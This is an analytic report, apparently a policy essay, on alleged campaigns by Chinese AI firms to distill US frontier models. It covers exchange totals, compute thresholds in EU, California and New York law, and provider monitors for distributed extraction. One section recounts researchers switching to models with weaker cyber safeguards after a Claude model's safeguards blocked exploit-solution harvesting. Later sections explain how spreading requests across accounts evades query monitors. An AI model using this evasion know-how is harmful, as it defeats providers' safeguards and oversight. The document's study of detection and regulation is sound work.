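Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and is the only party that can see the traffic to its models. Accusations before Anthropic's came without numbers. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. A letter to two US senators in June added Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In September, Anthropic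 accused seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. Google also disclosed a case in February, which Lawfare puts at 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

| Disclosed (2026) | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, by Google | Not given | Not given | 100,000 | Not given |
| February, by Anthropic | DeepSeek | Not given | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
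| February, by Anthropic | Moonshot | Not given | over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| February, by Anthropic | MiniMax | Not given | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| June, by Anthropic | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | Not given |
| September, by Anthropic | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning, long agentic tasks, software engineering |
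| September, by Anthropic | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Reasoning |
| September, by Anthropic | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Reasoning, coding sessions |
| September, by Anthropic | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, preparing training data |
| September, by Anthropic | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Conversations, coding sessions |

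The two Alibaba rows overlap in time and probably count some of the same exchanges, so adding them would be a mistake.

Alibaba's campaign was far larger than any of the experiments. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and its total was at least 140 times SWE-smith's, even counting SWE-smith's failed runs. The smallest campaigns were closer in size to the experiments. DeepSeek's first campaign, for example, had about one exchange for each trajectory that SWE-smith kept.

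### What the exchanges were for

An exchange in these totals is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over 3 million exchanges that took place over ten days in June, and says most of them cleaned up outputs Zhipu had already collected. Zhipu also had Claude write tasks and tests, and score and filter training data. Xiaomi used Claude to judge answers and to reconstruct programming environments from records of coding sessions. Alibaba used it to help build reinforcement-learning environments and to research model architectures. All of these uses can improve a student model, but they produce little output for the student to imitate.

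Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers chose what to ask about, so this data would cover whatever people use an AI model for.

The totals can also miss training data. SenseTime's data included other people's exchanges with Claude, which a count of SenseTime's own requests would leave out. Anthropic gives no count for SenseTime.

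With these cautions, exchanges can be roughly converted into software trajectories, which Shen and colleagues found take about 35 exchanges each. If all of Alibaba's exchanges had belonged to such trajectories, they would have made about 4.3 million trajectories, 20 times as many as in the largest public dataset discussed above. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have made about 370,000.

Most of the targets are broad skills. Agentic coding is one domain, but a company that sells a coding model needs it to work on any customer's software, in many languages and with different tools. The software experiments suggest that this breadth takes a large and varied dataset.

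DeepSeek's first campaign had one much narrower target. It included requests for alternative answers to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 150,000 exchanges served this purpose. But a company would plausibly want to copy this behaviour, and it appeared in the smallest of the three campaigns Anthropic disclosed that month.

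### Zhipu's campaign for cyber skills

According to Anthropic, Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, also pursued a dangerous skill. Before releasing GLM-5.3, its researchers wanted to distill the cyber abilities of leading US models. They made capture-the-flag challenges from public collections of known software flaws and wanted to train on a stronger model's solutions.

Zhipu's researchers began with Fable, the most capable Claude model on general release. Anthropic had given it stronger cyber safeguards than its earlier models, and these degraded the results until the researchers gave up on it. They then switched to two other models, expressly because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. They used the top model of another leading US company, which Anthropic doesn't name, to solve the challenges, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

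We can't tell the size of the cyber campaign from the 3.4 million exchanges Anthropic reported for Zhipu. Anthropic doesn't say how many of them concerned cybersecurity, or whether the total includes the campaign at all. It also couldn't have counted the most important exchanges, because another company's model produced the solutions. To produce its 486 trajectories, CTF-Dojo used at most about 316,000 exchanges with its teacher models, less than a tenth of Zhipu's reported traffic to Claude.

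It is also unclear how much the campaign achieved. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. But Fasano and colleagues published their analysis through Anthropic, and neither finding separates the effect of the distilled solutions from that of Zhipu's other training.

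The case does show that Zhipu, a serious developer, thought a frontier model's cyber outputs were worth pursuing, even after a safeguard stopped its first attempt. That safeguard responded to the content of the requests, not their number. But it protected only one model, and Zhipu found substitutes.

### The US government's advisory

On September 8, two days before Anthropic's report, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) have taken billions of tokens from US models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies describe distillation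 as the "critical core" of the companies' AI development.

They give no exchange count for each company, but they list many of the skills involved:

- **DeepSeek:** legal work, several kinds of writing, answering questions, acting as a coach or assistant, and agentic functions.
- **Moonshot:** software engineering and mathematics.
- **Alibaba:** software engineering, customer-service dialogue, and creating images and characters.
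- **MiniMax:** reasoning and software engineering.
- **StepFun:** coding and agentic functions.

Cybersecurity is not on any of these five lists. The agencies say Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model by mid-2026.

The advisory supports Anthropic's general picture, and it covers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Claude. It may not be independent evidence, since the agencies could have relied on the AI companies' own records. Some of its details look wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models came out after that. They also connect this data to DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but R1 first appeared in January 2025. Later versions of R1 and V3 could explain part of the discrepancy.

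The agencies' claim that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its newest model, Kimi K3, is doubtful for a different reason. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, only weeks after Fable 5 came out, and Fable 5 was unavailable for part of that time. AsiaOne reported that Anthropic disabled it worldwide because of US restrictions imposed on June 12. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mentions its Opus models but not Fable. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's.

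Still, a few weeks could have been enough to collect some data. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's earlier campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### How the companies and China replied

The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Alibaba also did not immediately respond to AsiaOne's request for comment in June or, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), after the September report.

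The Chinese government denied the accusations. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told reporters that China's AI was the result of "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" and urged the US to stop making unfounded accusations. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the commerce ministry accused the US of seeking a monopoly on AI and threatened countermeasures if the US suppressed Chinese companies on this pretext. The ministry also called the claims groundless and said distillation is common practice, including in the US. It had made both arguments in its earlier reply about Kimi K3, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

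The two arguments are in tension, but the one about common practice has some merit. Companies do distill one another's models in legitimate work, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out, and US developers face lawsuits over training on copyrighted work without permission. This is relevant to whether the campaigns were wrong or unusual, but it doesn't help settle whether they happened.

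Chinese state media have questioned Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime and attributed the June accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Anthropic does stand to gain from measures against its competitors, and it cited the February campaigns as support for export controls on advanced chips, which it already favoured.

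But the ministries have not rebutted the specific allegations, and neither, as far as is publicly known, have the companies (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, and its account gives specific dates, models and numbers. It is reasonable to accept that large campaigns took place, but to treat the exact totals and the stated purposes as one side's account.

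### How much did the data help?

People disagree about how much the campaigns affected the finished models. Anthropic argued in February that these Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from US models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, doubted this in the newsletter Interconnects.

Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next full model. Moonshot and MiniMax took far more, 16.4 million exchanges between them. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated that these contained roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considered ten times as much a very reasonable amount.

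The estimate depends on whether repeated text is counted. In SWE-smith's software runs, an average exchange comes to about 22,000 tokens, which is within Lambert's range, but only about 900 of those are new and the rest is repeated history. In the office tasks that Zeng and colleagues recorded, an exchange added about 2,400 new tokens. At these rates, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 15 to 40 billion tokens of distinct text, one or two times the size of the Olmo 3 set. Lambert's higher figure would be closer if most of the exchanges were single questions with very long answers.

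Lambert also had a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on these totals. The best models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning from their own attempts, which a teacher's outputs can't replace. He didn't think distillation was crucial to what the Chinese companies achieved in the later stages of training.

In August, Lambert still expected distillation to matter less over time, and added that good open-weight models could now replace closed ones as teachers. Lambert also thought the timing made it unlikely that Fable 5 had contributed to Kimi K3. The agencies later alleged that it had, but the dates and Anthropic's own report fit Lambert's view better.

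Anthropic's September figures weaken the part of Lambert's case that relies on small numbers. In August, Lambert described DeepSeek's known use of Claude as a very small number of samples, but in September Anthropic attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. At 900 to 2,400 new tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to about 140 to 360 billion tokens. Not all of that would be useful for training, but it is about nine times what Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected on the same assumption.

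Anthropic also says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns used. It gives no numbers, and fewer than 151 million could still be a very large number. If the comparison includes Xiaomi's campaign, the research used fewer than 400,000. That would be believable, because the public software experiments produced large gains with less.

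Anthropic and Lambert are partly talking about different things. A student model can gain a lot from a small dataset and still need a long programme of reinforcement learning to become a leading model. Lambert accepts that a company without a full training process for some ability can get a "massive" boost by quickly distilling data from the best model in that area. For a narrow dangerous skill, this concession matters more than Lambert's doubts about complete models, because someone who wanted only that skill might be satisfied with the first large gain.

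The US government's position has a similar gap. The April memorandum that Lebovic's tests contradicted, from the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, played down how good distilled models are, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The agencies now call distillation the core of how the Chinese companies develop AI. Both statements could be true if distillation saves a company a lot of time and money but doesn't bring it level with the frontier.

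Only the accused companies could determine how much the data contributed, by training the same model with and without it, and none has published such a comparison.

### Large campaigns and unseen small ones

The size of these campaigns is poor evidence of how much data a narrow skill needs. Large AI companies ran them to improve general models that they sell to millions of people, and had reasons to collect as much data as they could. They also used Claude for work that someone copying a published recipe could skip.

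Small campaigns would be less likely to appear in the public record. Anthropic lists massive volume concentrated in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts among the hallmarks of a distillation attack. It also says its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical ones. A provider with these priorities would publicize large campaigns first, even if it had also caught smaller ones.

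Every campaign in the table has at least 100,000 exchanges. The smallest dataset that clearly improved Shen and colleagues' student contained about 14,000, which Alibaba at its peak would have sent in about seven minutes. Perhaps nobody has tried to distill a dangerous skill with so few exchanges, or perhaps someone has and the provider didn't notice or didn't publish it. If the teacher was an open-weight model running on the developer's own computers, no provider would have had traffic to examine.

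## Would limits on computing or query volume catch it?

Limits on training computation would miss a narrow dataset. SWE-smith's teacher runs, including the failed ones, took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, and EU law starts to presume serious risk at 50,000 times that amount. Alarms on a provider's own traffic are more likely to catch the copying, at least when someone sends a million requests from one account. Neither has anything to measure if the teacher is an open-weight model running on private hardware.

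How badly a threshold misses depends on what it counts and who has to do the counting.

### Lines drawn at training

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

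California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. New York's RAISE Act will apply almost the same definition from January 1, 2027. Both states place their strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the revenue threshold as a way to target the largest AI companies.

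The amended New York law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power, 10²⁶ operations, to train the model. On a natural reading, someone who downloads a very large open-weight model and uses 10¹⁹ operations to fine-tune it into a student isn't a frontier developer, however much computing power the original company used. A court could disagree, since the same text adds the original training run to later modifications.

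The EU deals with this case more explicitly. As a rule of thumb, someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for it only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. Pan and colleagues' fine-tuning of their 32B student took at most 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a three-thousandth of the lower threshold.

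California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate computing threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. That is 150,000 times the computing used in SWE-smith's runs.

All these laws also rely on developers to calculate the total and report it. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's Act may cover even models that a company never releases. But someone who distils a skill to commit crimes is unlikely to notify the Commission, whatever the total.

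### Does generating the data count?

Recording a teacher model's runs isn't training, so a rule about training could easily leave it out. California's and New York's definitions don't mention it, but the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards its threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the student's developer must count all the computing used to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples the developer threw away. In the Commission's example, someone who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100. For SWE-Gym, that would mean counting all 6,048 runs, not just the 491 that Pan and colleagues kept.

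This is a sensible way to count, because it can't be fooled by heavy filtering. It still leaves out a lot:

- Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. Someone who downloads a published set of trajectories counts only the fine-tuning.
- The computing that trained the teacher doesn't count.
- Experiments in data generation don't count if they fail and the developer discards the results.
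- Data generation counts only towards the 10²⁵ test. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts just the computing that directly updates the parameters.

The student's developer has to do the counting, but may not know the size of a closed teacher. Without that, the developer can't confidently convert tokens into operations. Under the guidelines, the estimate should be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement, but a guess about a closed teacher's size could be wrong by a factor of ten.

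For a narrow dataset, even an error that large makes no difference. If the student is a 32B model whose pretraining took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, SWE-Gym's runs and the fine-tuning together add 3 × 10¹⁹, less than a thousandth of one percent of that. Developers notify the Commission of their total to two significant figures, so the whole project would be too small to show in the reported number.

New York briefly had a rule specifically for distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). That threshold was more than 500 times SWE-smith's total cost of roughly $9,000. The law also defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so it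 might not have covered a student that matched its teacher in only one skill, however much the distillation cost.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 removed the distillation clause, leaving only the 10²⁶ threshold. Even before that, the clause covered only distillation on the scale of a large company's project.

### Cloud reports and treaty caps

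A government could ask chip owners, rather than model developers, to report. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI did some of this. It required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, and it told the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

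A cluster needed about 100,000 H100 chips to reach the threshold, based on the Commission's guidelines, which put an H100's peak speed at just under 10¹⁵ operations per second. Shen and colleagues had 32 H100s. Their 3,000-trajectory project took about 280 H100-hours, which would look to a cloud company like a customer renting eight chips for a day and a half.

A government can set a lower threshold for narrower models it thinks are dangerous, as the order did for biology. Developers had to report most models at 10²⁶ operations, but those trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10²³. That lower threshold is still 500 times SWE-smith's total. It also wouldn't have applied to a student model that learned biology from a teacher's written answers, because text isn't sequence data.

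Export controls depend instead on who the customer is. Just Security proposed putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which would require a licence for exporting US technology to them. It acknowledged that this alone wouldn't stop them from renting chips through intermediaries, using data centers in Southeast Asia or carrying their training data abroad, so it also suggested barring US cloud companies from providing them with computing for AI training. Such a ban would apply to small jobs as well as large ones, provided the cloud company knows who the customer is. But a ban limited to training wouldn't cover running the teacher model to generate outputs for distillation.

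MIRI's draft international agreement is much stricter than any of these laws. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and move clusters more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. But it would let people keep using existing models, so recording a teacher model's runs would look like permitted use unless governments agreed to count it toward training compute, as the EU does.

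Even the monitoring threshold is 50 times SWE-smith's total, and the limit on clusters would still allow a narrow project. Based on Shen and colleagues' cost estimates, generating 17,906 runs with GLM-4.5-Air and training a 32B student on 5,016 of them would take about 1,300 H100-hours, or three and a half days on 16 chips.

| Rule | Line, in operations | Does generating the data count? | Who does the counting |
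|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Yes, unless the data is public | The student's developer |
| EU guidelines, modified models | A third of the original's training | Not for ordinary models | Whoever modifies the model |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Not mentioned | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10²⁶ | Not mentioned; distillation clause removed | The developer |
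| US executive order, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological sequences | Not mentioned | Developers and cluster owners |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ banned, 10²² monitored | Use of existing models stays legal | Governments and inspectors |

### Five orders of magnitude

Most estimates for a narrow dataset fall between about 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. The table below compares several projects with the EU's threshold, the lowest general one in force. As before, the estimates for teachers assume 100 billion active parameters, and all but the last assume that the provider caches repeated history.

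| Project | Operations | Number needed to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, kept trajectories only | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 5 million |
| SWE-Gym, all runs and the student's fine-tuning | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 330,000 |
| SWE-smith, all runs | 2 × 10²⁰ | 50,000 |
| Ahmad and colleagues' 207,489 trajectories, at 32,000 tokens each | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 7,500 |
| Alibaba's 151 million exchanges | 3 to 8 × 10²³ | 13 to 33 |

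No plausible correction would close this gap for the narrow projects. Even with a teacher ten times as large and no caching, SWE-smith's figure would be about 3 × 10²², still 300 times below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁰ would catch SWE-smith, but also any training run that kept a single H100 busy for a week, and there are far too many of those to inspect.

It might seem that a threshold would at least notice the distillation of many skills at once. Alibaba's is the largest campaign anyone has disclosed, and at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the teacher's share comes to

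2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (151 × 10⁶) × (10,000 to 25,000) ≈ 3 to 8 × 10²³ operations

Even this campaign is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Reaching that threshold through exchanges alone would take 2 to 5 billion exchanges, or roughly two to five years at Alibaba's peak rate.

These figures are probably too high because they count every token as new computation. If each exchange added only 900 to 2,400 new tokens and the provider cached the rest, the total would be 3 to 7 × 10²².

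The EU's rule on synthetic data could matter in one case, where the teacher had a trillion active parameters and there was no caching. Alibaba's exchanges would then come to 3 to 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and adding the 4 × 10²⁴ for a student's pretraining could take the total past the 10²⁵ threshold. But a company that runs a campaign on this scale also trains large models, which may exceed that threshold without distillation.

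### Counting requests instead

None of these laws limits how many requests a customer may send. Providers set their own thresholds for flagging accounts, and counting exchanges is a much better way to detect distillation than counting computing operations. SWE-smith needed at least half a million exchanges, which would stand out on an individual's account.

At the low end, distillation takes no more requests than ordinary work. Shen and colleagues' smallest useful dataset contains about 14,000 exchanges. A programmer who gives a coding agent ten tasks a day, at 35 requests each, sends that many in 40 working days. Testing a model once on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified takes about 17,500 requests, also at 35 per issue. A volume threshold low enough to flag the dataset would therefore also flag any customer who ran that benchmark.

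The provider can't rely on counting queries per account either, because a distiller can spread them across many accounts. According to Just Security, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February came from more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 each, although the distribution may have been very uneven. At that average, the 14,000-exchange dataset would need 21 accounts, and SWE-smith would need between 800 and 1,600. One proxy service in those campaigns ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

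Anthropic did find these campaigns, so spreading requests over many accounts doesn't guarantee secrecy. But counting requests per customer works only if the provider knows which accounts belong to the same customer, and linking them requires evidence other than volume.

### Teachers without a provider

Many developers no longer need a closed model as the teacher. Open-weight models produced most of the recent software trajectories, as well as the trajectories for Zeng and colleagues' office tasks and Zhuo and colleagues' hacking exercises.

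Anyone with enough chips can run such a teacher privately. No AI company has a log of the requests, so none can enforce a limit on queries. If the chips are rented, the cloud company sees only how many hours the customer uses and perhaps how much power the machines draw. If the developer owns the chips, there may be no outside observer.

This is a serious problem for thresholds, but it is less alarming than it first appears. Distilling a dangerous skill from an open-weight teacher into a smaller student makes the skill cheaper to use and available to people with fewer chips, but anyone who can run the teacher already has access to the skill.

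A developer who wants a skill that only closed models have must still query one of those models, so a provider's alarms have some value, though perhaps only for a short time. If open-weight models stay as close as GLM-5.2, which matched a Claude model only four months older in CAISI's cyber assessment, a provider will have months rather than years in which its traffic records could reveal that a new skill is being copied. That period will be shorter if a company distils the closed model and publishes the student's weights, because other developers can then distil the skill from the student without querying the original teacher.

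### What thresholds can still do

Many useful students are too small to exceed the computing threshold even when their pretraining is counted, though some larger ones may. The EU's guidelines do count the computing behind reused weights. But training even a 32B model on 36 trillion tokens takes only about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, the stronger of Zhuo and colleagues' two teachers, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to only 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

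If the base model is above the line, its original developer must assess it. The Commission says this developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification would change the risks, which suggests the developer should foresee the effects of small ones. This offers real protection if the developer tests what happens when someone fine-tunes the model on a few hundred dangerous examples. But whoever does the fine-tuning has no duty to tell anyone, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach its one-third line.

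Frontier-level skill may also plausibly take far more data than the public experiments used, since student models gained their last few points in software engineering slowly. That would make query-volume limits more likely to catch it, but not computing limits. Training that took 100 times as much computing as SWE-smith would still use only 1/500 of 10²⁵ operations. Reinforcement learning doesn't change this much. The two projects that Shen and colleagues used for comparison had enough chip time for about 3 × 10²¹ and 7 × 10²¹ operations, both below even the EU's lowest threshold for modified models.

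Query alarms become much more useful if a skill needs a lot of data. Recording as many trajectories as Ahmad and colleagues did, at 35 exchanges each, would take over 7 million exchanges, about half the number Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February.

The argument that small datasets add up works better for limits on query volume than for limits on computing. A company that wanted ten skills and collected a million exchanges for each would collect 10 million in total, which a provider might well notice. But it would take tens of thousands of projects the size of SWE-smith to bring one model to 10²⁵ operations. And someone who wants a single dangerous skill has no reason to collect data for the others.

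The best defence of these thresholds is that legislators meant them to select models for scrutiny, not to detect the transfer of a skill. Legislators use training computation because developers can estimate it before training starts and it combines the size of a model with the amount of data. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable measure at present. By this standard, a threshold works if it covers the powerful teacher model and makes its developer manage the risks, even if it misses every student model.

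I think that defence succeeds for the laws as they stand, with some qualifications.

 

New York's law requires the largest developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, but the topics it lists don't include the extraction of skills through ordinary requests. A developer could therefore comply fully without addressing distillation. An efficiently trained teacher might also use fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, in which case neither California's law nor New York's would cover the teacher or the student.

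The European Commission can correct such misses by designating a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But the model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, a standard that suits general ability better than a single skill. The guidelines also don't count a model as general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, however much computing went into it. A fine-tuned 32B language model would usually still qualify as general-purpose, but it would be hard to show that one skill made it equivalent to the most advanced models.

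Political pressure is mostly to raise the thresholds. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on local companies. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. In California, the Department of Technology may advise legislators to redefine which developers the law covers as technology changes, according to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53. A higher threshold may be reasonable for choosing which general models to examine, but distilling a narrow skill would fall even further below it.

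Whether an international cap on computing needs to catch a student model that copies an existing skill depends on what the agreement is for. If governments want to stop anyone from training a model more capable than those that already exist, such a student is mostly irrelevant, and missing it doesn't mean the cap has failed. If they also expect the cap to keep dangerous skills inside monitored facilities, it will fail wherever a capable open-weight teacher and a few unmonitored chips are available. The agreement would then have to control the release of the teacher's weights, because once someone has recorded the teacher's trajectories, the remaining work is too small for the cap to catch.

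## What could be checked instead of volume?

A volume threshold doesn't measure what the exchanges contain, so the obvious alternative is to read them. A provider can look for suspicious patterns, hide the reasoning that makes its model's outputs useful for training, or refuse to discuss dangerous subjects at all. A government can test the finished student model or send inspectors into data centers.

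A useful example for comparing these checks is Shen and colleagues' set of 3,000 software trajectories, which contains about 105,000 exchanges.

### Patterns in the requests

Large campaigns tend to reuse the same instructions, because a developer who wants a million examples in one format will usually write one set of instructions and send it with every question. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but the pattern becomes clear when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same skill.

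*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measured how much a monitor can learn from the questions when nothing else links the accounts. The monitor turns each account's questions into a topic profile, compares it with the previous month's traffic, and looks for a group of accounts whose topics have shifted in the same direction. If that group stands out more than nearly all the groups in past weeks, the monitor raises an alarm.

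Khilar added 50 distilling accounts to real chatbot traffic, each sending about 33 questions a week. The best-calibrated version of the monitor gave these results during development:

| What the 50 accounts sent | Weeks in which the monitor caught them |
|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems | 93% |
| Generated programming problems | 62% |
| Real users' questions on a narrow topic | 12% |
| Generated instructions on many subjects | 1% |
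| Real users' questions chosen at random | 1% |

Monitors that checked one account at a time caught almost nothing. In a final test on 17 later weeks of traffic, three versions of the group monitor caught the mathematics campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

The monitor detects a shared change of topic, which can have innocent causes. When Khilar simulated a customer running a standard mathematics benchmark from 3 or 10 accounts, the alarm went off in about 80% of weeks. No cleverer analysis of the questions can fully solve this problem. Suppose that a group of legitimate users who behave exactly like the distillers appears in a share π of weeks, and that the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. Khilar shows that the monitor can then catch the distillers in at most

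α / π

of weeks. If such a group appears one week in five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the limit is 0.01 / 0.2 = 5%.

Software trajectories are probably a hard case for a monitor, because companies use coding agents to fix bugs every week. If a distiller's requests looked just like theirs, π would be 1, and the monitor's detection rate would be no higher than its false-alarm rate. The distiller's tasks would also vary, as in SWE-smith, where the teacher attempted 8,686 different ones.

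A single account may not stand out by volume either. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) models a distilling account that sends about 132 requests a day and a heavy ordinary user who sends about 125. At the ordinary user's rate, 28 people would produce 105,000 exchanges in a month. In the model, the distiller's requests are more regular in timing and more uniform in wording. But coding agents also send requests automatically, with the same long instructions for every user, so these clues would be less helpful for detecting an account that collects trajectories.

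In Khilar's main tests, distilling accounts also made up at least 14% of all accounts. When the share was 2.5% or less, no version of the monitor caught enough campaigns at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Fifty distilling accounts would be 2.5% of the users at a provider with 2,000 users, but the largest providers have many millions.

An alarm can also come too late. When Khilar trained a very small model on 10,000 questions from the mathematics campaign, its score on a school mathematics test rose by 15.9 points. The monitor typically caught this campaign in its first week, when the distiller already had enough data for a gain of 8.8 points. A different student that already had the skill gained 9.8 points from 100 questions, and no more from 900. Monitoring did limit distillers whose student lacked the skill. The campaigns that escaped every version of the monitor produced at most 42% of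 the gain from the easily detected one, though this result comes from one small student and one test.

#### From one account to the rest

When the alarm was right, it usually identified only 12% to 31% of the distilling accounts. A provider can find more of them from the timing of their requests, because accounts run by the same software tend to take turns in recognisable ways. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) started with a fifth of a campaign's accounts and ranked the others by how closely their timing matched. Within 20 minutes, the method ranked a campaign account above an ordinary one 92% to 100% of the time for several kinds of software. On real traffic from an AI service, it also found two existing groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that were passing on requests.

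The method needs some other means of identifying the first few accounts. When Khilar searched the real traffic without them, the search failed. Timing also shows only that accounts share software, so a company that spreads its work over several accounts can look identical to a distillation campaign. If a distiller uses only one account, there is nothing to link. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies also spread their campaigns over several providers, so even a provider that linked all its own accounts might see only part of the activity.

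### Hiding the teacher's reasoning

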